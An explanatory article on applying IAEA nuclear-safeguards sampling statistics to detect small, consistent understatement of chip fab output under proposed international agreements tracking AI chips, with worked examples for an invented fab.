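# Detecting small, consistent understatement of chip fab output by statistical sampling

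## What a chip fab declares and how its output could be understated

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, turns blank discs of silicon into finished chips. Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would have governments track the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, partly at the fabs. A fab under such an agreement would report how much it made. If it understated its output by roughly the same small proportion every month, it could build up a stock of chips unknown to the inspectors without any single record looking badly wrong.

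The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with a similar problem. It checks the accounts of civil nuclear plants by measuring a sample of items and comparing the results with the operator's records, and its methods account for falsifications too small to stand out in any one item. An inspectorate could apply the same statistics to wafers and chips, but it would have to make assumptions about error rates in fabs, since the IAEA's figures come from nuclear plants.

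### Wafers, dies and yield

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across at an advanced plant. Wafers move through the fab in lots, commonly of 25, and a lot can take months to complete all the steps. A finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits called dies. A die is a single chip before the manufacturer cuts it out and packages it. The die count is the number of dies on a wafer, working or not. An electrical test separates working dies from faulty ones, and the yield is the share that pass.

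Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production in a given period, and wafer outs are the finished wafers that leave. Scrap is what the fab throws away in between. The output that matters to an agreement follows from three of these quantities:

good dies = wafer outs × die count × yield

Take an invented fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with 50 candidate dies on each and a yield of 60%. It makes 300,000 good dies. Now suppose that it understates each factor by 2%, and so declares 9,800 wafers, 49 dies per wafer and a yield of 58.8%. (A 2% understatement of a 60% yield is 1.2 percentage points.) The declared output is about 282,400 dies, and the fab keeps about 17,600. The hidden share is

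1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 0.0588

or nearly 6%. The fab could hide just as much by telling the truth about wafers and die count and declaring a yield of 56.5%. But if inspectors check each figure separately, spreading the lie suits the fab better, because each check then has to find a gap of only 2%.

Some of the three figures are easier to falsify than others. The chip's layout fixes the die count at the same whole number for every wafer of that product, so an inspector can check it by counting the dies on one wafer. If a wafer holds 50 dies, omitting just one understates the count by 2%. Yield is easier to falsify because it depends on the test program and on where the fab sets the pass limits, and a fab could also record some working dies as failures.

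The wafer balance ties wafer outs to other records. It is wafer starts plus opening work in progress, minus wafer outs, scrap and closing work in progress, and it equals zero when the records are accurate. Suppose the invented fab started 10,300 wafers, had 20,000 in progress at the beginning of the month and 20,100 at the end, and scrapped 200. If it declares 9,800 wafer outs when the true number is 10,000, it must record the other 200 elsewhere to keep the balance at zero. Recording them as scrap doubles the scrap figure, which an inspector might notice. Recording them as work in progress changes that figure by only 1%, but if the fab does this every month, after a year it must account for 2,400 wafers that are not on the floor. Nuclear material can be hidden in a similar way. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists measured discards and transfers to waste among the entries that can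 conceal a diversion if nobody verifies them. Wafers that never enter the records don't affect the balance, so detecting them requires a different kind of test.

### What the proposals ask of fabs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check another's claims about its AI projects. One of its three example goals is to know where the AI chips are. An inspectorate would first locate the chips, either through self-reports backed by physical inspection or by monitoring fabs, and would then track them with cameras or secure hardware on the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. They also assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state, which makes understatement at a fab harder to detect because the state could make its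 false records agree with each other. Inspectors would not have to rely on statistics alone, since Scher and Thiergart count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the ways to verify claims about chip production.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a fuller scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large training runs, locate existing AI chips, track newly produced ones and monitor their use. Nobody could hold a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, contains one processor die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips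 to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If the invented fab made H100 dies, one month's hidden output would be enough for about 1,100 times the permitted concentration.

An H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so anyone using 17,600 hidden dies would also have to hide about 88,000 stacks. Notes on one draft treaty article about chip production recommend monitoring memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as fabs, which would give inspectors several chances to notice a surplus. But a cheater could store the dies until memory became available. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that this "die bank"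 sustained its production through 2024 and 2025.

No agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require a fab to declare its output. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not yet exist. It is therefore an assumption that a fab would declare its wafer outs, die count and yield, though a natural one, since an inspector needs all three to work out how many good dies to expect.

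### How accurate the figures would have to be

The tolerable error depends on what the agreement limits. In an online exchange about a deal between two countries over their chip stocks, one participant thought that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, partly because ordinary business records would exist from before anyone began to falsify them. The participant thought this would be accurate enough for a minimal deal. Another replied that deeper cuts need more accurate counts, because a country that should destroy 90% of its chips but has 5% uncounted would keep about 50% more chips than intended.

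The arithmetic supports the reply, since a 5% error looks harmless under a loose cap but quite serious under a deep cut. Suppose a country hides a share *h* of its true stock and may keep a share *r* of the stock it declares. It should keep *r* of its true stock, but it actually keeps *r*(1 − *h*) + *h*. If *h* is 5% and half the stock must be destroyed, the country keeps 52.5% instead of 50%, an excess of 5%. If 90% must be destroyed, it keeps 14.5% instead of 10%, an excess of 45%. That excess rises to 53% if the hidden share is 5.9%, which is the result of three understatements of 2%.

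Even a small percentage of output can be a large number of chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts the 2025 output of US chip firms at 3.67 million B300-equivalents, a unit that measures processing power relative to Nvidia's flagship B300. Understating that output by 5.9% would hide about 216,000 B300-equivalents, more than the highest of IFP's five estimates of Huawei's entire output that year.

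The second participant doubted that outsiders could catch such an understatement without entering the fab, because SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50% over Huawei's production in 2025. That figure is roughly correct, although the size of the gap depends on the unit. In B300-equivalents, IFP gives 146,000 for SemiAnalysis and 95,000 for Bloomberg, so SemiAnalysis's estimate is 54% higher. The lowest of the five estimates is 40,000.

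The disagreement looks larger when counted in chips rather than dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei produced 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 653,000 were the more advanced 910C. Bloomberg's report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, implies about 300,000 of the 910C, less than half as many. But it also gives a figure of up to 1 million dies for the whole Ascend range, and each 910C holds two dies. If the other chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate have one die each, its total is about 1.46 million dies, again 46% above Bloomberg's upper figure.

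Other figures differ more widely. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes a US official who put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips or fewer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, which is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000.

Some of this spread comes from people counting different things. Bloomberg's projections include dies already in inventory, and the SemiAnalysis figure includes dies made by TSMC. Yield is also uncertain, and IFP cites estimates for Huawei's AI chips that range from 5% to 20%. None of these analysts had access to a formal declaration or to the production line, though an agreement would presumably give inspectors both. Outside estimates that disagree by half cannot expose a 2% understatement, so inspectors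 would need their own measurements.

### Large lies about a few lots, small lies about many

In nuclear verification, a defect is a statistically significant difference between the operator's record of an item and the inspectors' measurement of it. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, in which all or most of the item's declared amount is false; partial defects, in which a substantial part is false; and bias defects, in which only a small fraction is false.

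The invented fab shows why the size matters. Its 10,000 wafers make 400 lots, and each lot yields 750 good dies (ignoring for the moment that real yields vary from lot to lot). Suppose the fab wants to hide 6,000 dies, or 2% of the month's output. It can do so in any of these ways:

| Type of defect | Lots falsified | Good dies declared per falsified lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 8 | 0 |
| Partial | 24 | 500 |
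| Bias | 400 | 735 |

An inspector who re-tests one of the eight lots with a declared output of zero will see the fraud at once, but most small samples will contain none of them. With the bias defect, every lot in the sample has a false declaration, but each is wrong by only 15 dies in 750, and a careful inspector's own count could easily be off by that much.

### Errors, tests and alarms

Whether inspectors can distinguish an understatement of 15 dies in 750 from an honest disagreement depends on the kind of measurement error. Random error varies from item to item, as when a test probe makes poor contact with one die and good contact with the next, and it averages out over many measurements. Systematic error is common to a whole group of measurements. If the inspectors' tester is set slightly too strict, it will fail a few good dies in every lot, and testing more lots will not reduce the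 error. Assuming a random error of 3% per lot and a systematic error of 1%, averaging over 100 lots reduces the random error to 0.3% but leaves the systematic error at 1%.

A bias defect is a falsification by the operator, but the IAEA also uses "bias" for systematic measurement error that persists over the whole period under study. The two can look identical in the data, since a fab that understates yield by 2% and an inspector's tester that reads 2% too high both produce a steady gap of 2%. Inspectors can estimate part of their own systematic error by measuring standards, which in a fab might be reference wafers with a known number of working dies, but some unknown error will remain after the correction.

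Tests differ in how much of a measurement they use. An attributes test checks each item for a yes-or-no result, such as whether the number of wafers in a lot matches the record. A variables test uses the size of the difference. For example, inspectors re-test the dies in 50 lots and check whether the average gap between measured and declared yield is larger than measurement error would explain. In a hybrid, which the IAEA calls a variables test in attribute mode, inspectors measure a quantity but use the result only to pass or fail the item. An example is a rule that flags any lot whose measured yield is more than 5% away from its declared yield, which discards most of the information about a 2% gap.

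Every such test can raise an alarm over an honest declaration or miss a false one. The false-alarm probability is the chance that an honest declaration raises an alarm. The IAEA generally keeps it small and gives 1% as an example. At that level, an honest fab tested once a month would face a false alarm about once in eight years. The detection probability is the chance that a falsification of a specified kind and size raises an alarm. If it is 50% for a 2% understatement of yield, a fab that understates by that amount has an even chance of passing any given test. Moving the alarm threshold improves one probability at the expense of the other, so a claim that a test "detects" an understatement is not very informative unless it includes both probabilities and the size of the understatement.

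### The sign runs the other way

These tests address diversion in which a nuclear operator takes some material out of a container and leaves the record unchanged, so the record shows more than the container holds. When a fab understates its output, its records instead show less than it made. The IAEA subtracts the inspector's value from the operator's, which gives a positive number when material is missing but would give a negative one for the fab. Reversing the subtraction is simpler for fabs. The difference statistic, *D*, is then the average of measured minus declared values in the sample, scaled up to all items, and a positive *D* points to understatement.

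The algebra still works when inspectors look for a surplus instead of a shortage, but their task becomes harder in practice. A shortage stays in the container unless the operator puts the material back, whereas a fab can remove a surplus before anyone measures it. While a wafer is whole, a re-test will find more working dies than the fab recorded, because the undeclared ones are still on it. Once the fab has cut up the wafer and taken the extra dies away, what remains can match the declaration exactly. Inspectors would therefore have to choose and measure their lots after the fab has committed to a figure but before it can separate the dies.

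## Theory of pass-fail checks on individual items

An inspector can look for false records by checking randomly chosen items against their records and raising an alarm if even one record is wrong. Part F of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) calls this a zero-acceptance-number plan, because the inspector tolerates no defects in the sample. The IAEA chose it because it minimises the number of checks. The number needed depends on how many records are false and on whether the inspector would recognise a false one.

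### Deriving the sample size

Suppose that three wafers out of ten have false records and the inspector checks five, as in a worked example with the same numbers in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024). There are 252 ways to choose five wafers from ten, and 21 of them include only wafers with true records. If every choice is equally likely, the inspector misses the fraud with probability 21/252, or about 8%.

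More generally, let *N* be the number of items, *d* the number with false records and *n* the number that the inspector checks. The probability of missing the fraud, β (beta), is

β = C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The detection probability is 1 − β. This is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement.

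The inspector knows *N* and chooses β, but also needs a value for *d*. The IAEA calculates it from a goal amount *M*, the quantity of material whose loss the inspectors want to detect. If an average item holds *x*, a diverter who empties every item he touches has to falsify *M*/*x* items. Inspectors plan for this case because it requires the fewest false records, which makes them hardest to find.

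No simple rearrangement of the exact formula gives *n*, but it can be written as a product of *d* factors:

β = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

The first factor is the chance that the first falsified item escapes the sample, the second is the chance that the next one escapes too, and so on. None of the later factors is larger than the first, which equals 1 − *n*/*N*. Putting the first factor in place of all the others therefore gives a value for β that is slightly too high, and a sample that is slightly too large. With *d* = *M*/*x*, the result is the IAEA's formula:

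*n* = *N*(1 − β^(*x*/*M*))

The inspector rounds the answer up to a whole number.

The IAEA applied this formula to a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. The plant has 12,000 items of feed material, each containing 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of missing a loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so *n* is 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)), or 469.9, which rounds up to 470 items to check. For the invented fab that hides 6,000 dies by declaring no output from eight of its 400 lots, the same formula gives a sample of 125 lots.

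The IAEA's plan allows for a diverter who takes a little from several groups of items. It sets the sample in each group as if the whole goal amount were missing from that group. The uranium plant has seven groups, and the inspectors check 994 items in all. If the diverter takes 600 kg of the 1,500 kg goal amount from the feed material, the inspectors have a 30% chance of missing it there. But he has to go undetected in every group he takes from, and the overall chance of that is 4.4% for one split that the IAEA worked through. In a fab, the groups could be products or months. Falsifying whole lots in several months would not help the fab, provided that inspectors planned each month's sample for the full amount.

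### A better instrument for medium-sized defects

The first check on an item can be very crude. One of the IAEA's examples is tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should. A diverter who knows this will take only part of the contents.

The IAEA gives the crude check a threshold γ (gamma), a fraction of an average item's contents, and assumes that the check always catches a falsification larger than γ and never catches a smaller one. For tipping, γ might be 0.5. For an instrument that gives a reading, the IAEA suggests a γ of four times the relative standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements, so a relative standard deviation of 5% gives a γ of 0.2. When in doubt, it prefers a γ that is too high, because the next sample is then larger than necessary rather than too small.

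A diverter who stays just below the threshold has to falsify *M*/(γ*x*) items. The inspectors look for them with a more accurate instrument, using the hybrid test described earlier, which the manual calls "variables inspection in the attributes mode". The sample size is

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(γ*x*/*M*))

With a γ of 0.2 in the uranium example, the diverter can take at most 4 kg from an item and must falsify 375 items instead of 75, so the inspectors need only 96 accurate measurements. If the fab hides the 6,000 dies by understating 24 lots by a third, the inspectors need to sample 47 lots instead of 125, provided their test can reliably recognise an understatement of that size.

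The formula assumes that the better instrument detects every defect it measures. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, allow for an instrument that sometimes fails. Their basic method treats its error as systematic, so an instrument that misses one defect of a given size will miss the others of that size too. The overall detection probability is then the chance that the sample contains a defect multiplied by the chance that the instrument detects it. If the instrument's chance is 97%, the sample's chance has to be about 98% to reach 95% overall, and the uranium example needs 606 checks instead of 470. If the instrument's chance is only 94%, no sample is large enough to reach 95%.

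The IAEA's manual calculates the sample size for each instrument separately. *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification* (Franklin, 1988) describes an algorithm that sets the sample sizes for several instruments together, allowing for the defects that the less precise ones would find.

### Defects too small to see on one item

The diverter can also spread the 1,500 kg across all 12,000 items, taking only 125 grams from each, or about 0.6% of its contents. If the accurate instrument has an error of 1% (an assumed figure), a 0.6% gap looks like ordinary measurement error. A pass limit tight enough to catch it would fail a large share of the items that nothing was taken from, while the usual limit of three or more standard deviations would pass nearly every item with material missing. Lu and colleagues say that a defect goes undetected if it is smaller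 than about one standard deviation of the instrument's error.

Checking more items does not solve this problem, since the inspectors could measure all 12,000 and pass every one. With 12,000 falsified items, the formula misleadingly gives a sample size of three, because it is based on the assumption that an inspector who measures a falsified item will recognise it.

The invented fab's 2% bias defect is also too small to detect in one lot, given the 3% random error assumed earlier. The IAEA uses the difference statistic, *D*, for defects of this size.

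### When inspectors can count without error

Pass-fail checks miss the small understatement only because measurements have errors. A die count can be exact, since an inspector could count the 50 dies on one of the hypothetical fab's wafers from a photograph. If the fab has declared a die count for each wafer, any mismatch, even of one die, is a defect.

This makes a uniform understatement the worst choice for the fab. Suppose it wants to hide 2% of the 500,000 candidate dies on its 10,000 wafers. It can omit one die from every wafer or a larger number from fewer wafers. The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection:

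| Dies omitted per falsified wafer | Wafers falsified | Sample by the IAEA formula | Exact sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 15 | 14 |
| 25 | 400 | 75 | 74 |
| 50 | 200 | 149 | 148 |

If the fab omits one die from every wafer, the first wafer an inspector checks will expose it. To hide 2% of the dies through the die count, the fab must falsify at least 200 wafers, because each wafer has only 50 dies to omit. Falsifying exactly 200 is the hardest case to detect, and about 149 checks are enough for it, though a declared count of zero would attract attention anyway.

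Much smaller amounts take many more checks to find. If the fab hides 0.1% of its dies by omitting all the dies on ten wafers, the inspectors need nearly 2,600 checks. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, illustrate the same weakness with audits of private datasets. An auditor who draws each item with 10% probability has a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

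The exception depends on what the fab declares. If it reports only a monthly total of dies, an inspector has no record to compare with an individual wafer. The agreement would also have to define a candidate die, so that incomplete circuits at the edge of the wafer did not cause mismatches at an honest fab. The exception does not cover yield, because a fab can record working dies as failures without changing the die count. Inspectors would have to retest the rejected dies to find the working ones.

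Even an exact count can produce false alarms, because people make clerical mistakes. If one in 1,000 honestly kept wafer records were wrong, a sample of 149 would contain at least one such record about 14% of the time. The IAEA treats a defect as the start of an investigation. Inspectors could check the whole group or let the operator correct its records before another inspection, but the IAEA thought they would most likely work out how much the error affects the plant's material balance.

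### Fixing the list before the draw

All these probabilities hold only if the fab fixes its declarations before it knows which wafers the inspectors will choose. Otherwise it could correct the records of the chosen wafers and leave the rest false. Karamuk and colleagues propose a way to enforce this order when neither side trusts the other to draw the sample. The audited party registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers, and a public source of random numbers then determines the sample.

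The audited party must also get only one random draw of the sample. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 100 items, a single draw misses all the bad items with a probability of 35%. If the party can secretly make five draws and publish the best, the probability is 88%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the servers refuse a second registration under the same name. A fab could register its wafer records in the same way, though sampling would still not detect wafers missing from the list.

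### How accurate the formula is

Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's approximation gives either the exact sample size or one to three items too many in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. For the uranium plant, the exact calculation gives 469 instead of 470 and 94 instead of 96.

A difference of three occurs in another of the IAEA's examples, a store of 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. The goal amount is 8 kg, and the formula gives a sample of 48. It assumes that the diverter empties 21.3 containers, though in practice he would need 22. With 22 false records, the exact sample is 45. The manual also provides a closer approximation:

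*n* = ½(1 − β^(*x*/*M*))(2*N* − *M*/*x* + 1)

This gives the exact answer in both uranium cases, and in the plutonium case too if *M*/*x* is first rounded up to 22. The IAEA recommended considering it when each check is expensive.

Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, showed that better approximations could reduce the number of samples for the more accurate instrument while still erring on the safe side. Kim, in *A comparison of sample allocation*, noted that the IAEA's formula is one of two binomial approximations, and that which is better depends on whether there are more false records than checks. The second uranium example has 375 false records and fewer than 100 checks. The alternative formula, β ≈ (1 − *d*/*N*)^*n*, gives 95 checks for that example, which is closer to the exact figure of 94.

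Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States uses exact tables instead. Wendelberger calculated them in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* for defect rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. At a 3% rate and 95% confidence, an inventory of 100 items needs 63 checks, while inventories of 15,000 and 10 million both need 99. Likewise, if 2% of a fab's wafers have false records, 149 checks are enough to find at least one with 95% confidence, however many wafers the fab makes.

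### Items of unequal size

Assuming that every item holds the same amount can cause a more serious error. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) considers a diverter who empties as few items as possible to obtain his goal amount. When contents vary, the number of items he needs also varies, as does a given plan's probability of detecting the diversion. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) had already shown how to adjust sample sizes, first for items whose weights cluster around a few values and then for more general patterns.

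Yields differ between lots, so the problem would also arise in a fab. The 125-lot sample assumes that the fab must omit eight lots of 750 good dies each to hide 6,000. If its best lots yield 1,000 each, omitting six is enough, and the detection probability falls from 95% to about 90%. Restoring it to 95% takes a sample of 158 lots. Die counts don't have this problem within a single product, because every omitted wafer hides the same number of dies.

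## Theory of tests on the average difference

A 2% understatement is too small to see in one lot, but it shifts the gap between measured and declared output in the same direction every time, so it remains when inspectors average the gaps over many lots. The difference statistic, *D*, is based on this average. The IAEA's manual cites a proof that when every item is falsified by the same amount, no other statistic has a better chance of detecting it. As of 1982, nobody had found the best statistic for falsifications of varying size, though the IAEA expected *D* to perform almost as well.

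### Defining *D* and its variance

Suppose that a group contains *N* items and the inspectors measure *n* of them. *D* is *N* times the average difference between measured and declared values, so it estimates the understatement of the whole group. Each difference has three parts:

measured − declared = understatement + systematic error + random error

The declared value may come from a measurement with errors, so the random and systematic error terms each combine the fab's error with the inspectors'. If the two parties' errors are independent, their variances add. Let *sR* be the standard deviation of the combined random error and *sS* that of the combined systematic error.

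Averaging doesn't change the systematic error. The average of *n* independent random errors has a variance of *sR*²/*n*. The average difference therefore has a variance of *sR*²/*n* + *sS*², and multiplying the average by *N* multiplies its variance by *N*²:

variance of *D* = *N*²(*sR*²/*n* + *sS*²)

*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula for errors that don't depend on an item's size.

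An error that both parties share cancels out of the difference. The IAEA, for example, assumes that inspectors and operators take material samples in the same way, so that any systematic sampling error cancels. In a fab, this cancellation could hide understatement. If the inspectors re-tested wafers with the fab's own test program, and the fab had set the program to reject some working dies, both yields would be too low by the same amount and *D* would stay near zero. The inspectors would need to set the pass limits themselves.

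Manufacturers also use variables tests, but the standard plans in ASQ's *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures* are used to check whether a product meets a specification limit, whereas inspectors would be checking whether records are accurate.

### The sample-size formula

If the declaration is honest, *D* is zero on average and only measurement error moves it away from zero. Inspectors raise an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations gives a false-alarm probability of 5%.

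Now suppose that the fab understates every item by *d* (which was the number of false records in the pass-fail formulas, but is now the size of the understatement). *D* is then centred on *N* × *d*. For it to exceed the threshold 95% of the time, its centre must lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The two distances add up to 3.29 standard deviations. Calling this number *K* and dividing by *N* gives

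*d* = *K* × √(*sR*²/*n* + *sS*²)

and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = *sR*² / ((*d*/*K*)² − *sS*²)

The table applies this formula to a random error of 5% per item, first with a systematic error of 0.5% and then with none. Burr and colleagues assume 5% and 0.5% for the inspectors' errors in a simulated nuclear inspection, so neither figure comes from a fab.

| Understatement of every item | Measurements needed, *sS* = 0.5% | Measurements needed, *sS* = 0 |
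|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 11 |
| 3% | 43 | 31 |
| 2% | 210 | 68 |
| 1% | Impossible | 271 |

The simulated operator also has random errors of 1% and systematic errors of 0.1%. Including them raises the number of measurements needed to detect a 2% understatement from 210 to 238.

In the invented fab's lots of 750 good dies, a random error of 5% is 37.5 dies and a systematic error of 0.5% is 3.75 dies. If the inspectors re-test 210 of the month's 400 lots, the standard deviation of *D* is about 1,820 dies, so they raise an alarm when *D* exceeds 3,000. A fab that understates every lot by 2% hides 6,000 dies, so *D* will be around 6,000 and has a 5% chance of falling below 3,000. However, this detection rate requires the inspectors to re-test more than half of the month's production.

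### The smallest understatement a test can detect

The number of measurements needed rises steeply as the understatement gets smaller. With the same errors, detecting an understatement of 1.8% takes 507 measurements, and detecting one of 1.7% takes nearly 1,500. At 1.645%, which is *K* × *sS*, the denominator of the formula reaches zero. Below that, no sample is large enough, because even an unlimited number of measurements would remove only the random error.

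This limit applies to a test with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. The test can still detect a smaller understatement, but less reliably. With 210 measurements, it detects a 2% understatement 95% of the time and a 1% understatement half the time. Unlimited measurements would raise the detection rate for a 1% understatement to 64%. Lowering the false-alarm probability to 1% raises *K* to 3.97 and the limit to 1.99%, so detecting a 2% understatement 95% of the time would take almost 7,000 measurements.

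Inspectors should therefore care more about systematic error than random error. The errors first assumed for the invented fab were 3% random and 1% systematic. With these errors, each measurement is more precise than in the table because the random error is smaller, but the smallest understatement that a test can reliably detect doubles to 3.3%. Inspectors would detect a 2% understatement at most 64% of the time, however many lots they re-tested.

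Correcting for the error found on a standard, such as a reference wafer, helps only if the standard's assigned value is accurate enough. After the correction, the remaining variance is the variance of the assigned value plus the variance of the average measurement. In one IAEA example, a laboratory analysed a plutonium standard 12 times and got an average 0.027 percentage points below the assigned value. But the assigned value was uncertain by 0.04 points, so correcting for the difference would have increased the estimated systematic error to 0.042 points. In another IAEA example, operators weighed a standard of known mass 42 times, and a correction would have cut the scale's estimated error from 0.23 grams to 0.07. A fab's reference wafers would be useful only if somebody had established the number of working dies on them more accurately than an ordinary test does.

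### Checking items one at a time

Burr and colleagues describe two tests that the IAEA applies to the same pairs of measurements. One uses *D*, and the other is the hybrid pass-fail test, with a limit for each item such as three standard deviations.

With a 5% random error and no systematic error, 68 measurements are enough for the *D* test to detect a 2% understatement with 95% probability. The inspectors could instead check each of those 68 lots against a three-sigma limit of 15%. An accurately reported lot exceeds the limit with a probability of 0.135%. A lot understated by 2% exceeds it if the random error is larger than 13%, or 2.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.47%. Over 68 lots, the inspectors would have about a 27% chance of detecting the fraud and a 9% chance of a false alarm. The *D* test uses the same data but is more likely to detect the fraud and less likely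 to raise a false alarm.

More measurements would not make the separate checks practical. The inspectors would need to measure 641 lots for a 95% detection probability, which is more than the fab makes in a month. With that many lots, an honest fab would face a false alarm 58% of the time.

The separate checks work much better if the fab concentrates the falsification. If it hides 6,000 dies by understating 24 lots by a third, almost any of those lots will exceed the 15% limit if inspectors measure it. The IAEA plans for both possibilities by calculating one sample size for medium-sized defects in individual items and another for *D*, and inspectors use the larger in each group. A fab that wanted to avoid detection would have to consider both tests, since they use the same measurements.

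### Comparing each item with its own record

The variance formula doesn't include real variation between items, because each measurement is paired with the fab's declaration for the same item. One lot might have a yield of 55% and another 65%, but each lot's true yield appears in both the measurement and the declaration, so it cancels when the inspectors subtract one from the other.

If the fab declares only an average yield for the month, the inspectors have to compare it with the average yield of their sample. They might then draw unusually good lots by chance and wrongly conclude that the fab understated its yield. The IAEA warns that this could be a major source of error when an operator has no measured values for individual items.

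Suppose that true yields vary between lots with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. With a 5% measurement error as well, the variance for one lot is five times as large as it would be from measurement error alone, because 10² + 5² is 125 and 5² is 25. If there is no systematic error and the inspectors are sampling from a very large number of lots, they need 339 lots instead of 68 to detect a 2% understatement.

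For the invented fab's 400 lots, the inspectors would need to sample 202. The average of a sample that includes half of all the lots varies less by chance than one drawn from a much larger population, and statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance between items by (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If the inspectors measured all 400 lots, this variance would disappear, though the measurement errors would remain. A sample of 202 is still about three times the paired sample, so an agreement that required a declared yield for each lot, instead of a monthly average, would save the inspectors a great deal of work.

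The cancellation is not perfect if errors grow with the size of the item. Burr and colleagues derive another variance formula for that case, in which variation between items affects even paired differences. The effect would be small in this example, since a 10% variation between lots increases the random part of the variance by only about 1%.

### Errors that last a month and errors that persist

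Whether inspectors can lower the limit by collecting data for longer depends on how long their systematic errors last. The IAEA distinguishes a long-term systematic error, which affects all the measurements under study, from a short-term one, which affects only some of them. If the inspectors recalibrate their tester every month, a calibration error affects every lot that month, and the next calibration replaces it with a different error. An error in the reference wafers used for every calibration affects every month in the same way.

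Within one month's data the two errors act in the same way, and the inspectors cannot separate them. Over *m* months with the same number of measurements in each, the short-term error averages out but the long-term one does not. If *n* is now the total number of measurements, the variance of the average difference is

*sR*²/*n* + (short-term error)²/*m* + (long-term error)²

If the 0.5% systematic error in the table combines a short-term error of 0.4% with a long-term error of 0.3% (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²), it falls to 0.32% over 12 months, and the smallest reliably detectable understatement falls from 1.645% to about 1.06%. The inspectors would then need only 20 lots a month for a year to detect an understatement of 1.5%, which is impossible with one month's data. Waiting longer could never bring the smallest reliably detectable understatement below 0.99%, which is 3.29 times the long-term error.

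The delay matters because an understatement of 1.5% would have hidden 54,000 of the invented fab's good dies by the end of the year. The calculation also assumes that the fab keeps understating by the same proportion and that each month's calibration error is independent of the last. The IAEA thought recalibration was a step in the right direction, but considered it a mistake to suppose that extensive recalibration would eliminate systematic errors.

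Inspectors can also use several laboratories to average out short-term errors without waiting. In one of the IAEA's examples, sending the samples to four laboratories instead of one reduced the standard deviation of this error from 181 kg of uranium to 123 kg. Several independently calibrated testers could serve the same purpose at a fab.

When inspectors combine data from different periods, they must not treat the short-term errors as random. The IAEA illustrated this with 17 measurements of a uranium standard, made on four occasions. Ignoring the grouping by occasion gave a standard deviation of 0.006 percentage points for the average. Allowing for differences between occasions nearly doubled it, to 0.011. An inspectorate that ignored such differences in a year of fab data would set its alarm threshold too low and accuse honest fabs too often.

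### Allowing for unequal falsification

The sample-size formula assumes that the fab understates every lot by the same proportion. If it falsifies only some of them, *D* also depends on how many of the falsified lots the sample happens to contain. This extra uncertainty makes it harder to guarantee a high probability of detection.

The IAEA allows for it by assuming that the random part of the variance is four times as large when there is falsification. The alarm threshold stays the same, because inspectors set it for an honest operator. Only the second half of the calculation changes:

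*d* = 1.645 × √(*sR*²/*n* + *sS*²) + 1.645 × √(4*sR*²/*n* + *sS*²)

With a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%, this raises the sample needed to detect a 2% average understatement from 210 to about 507.

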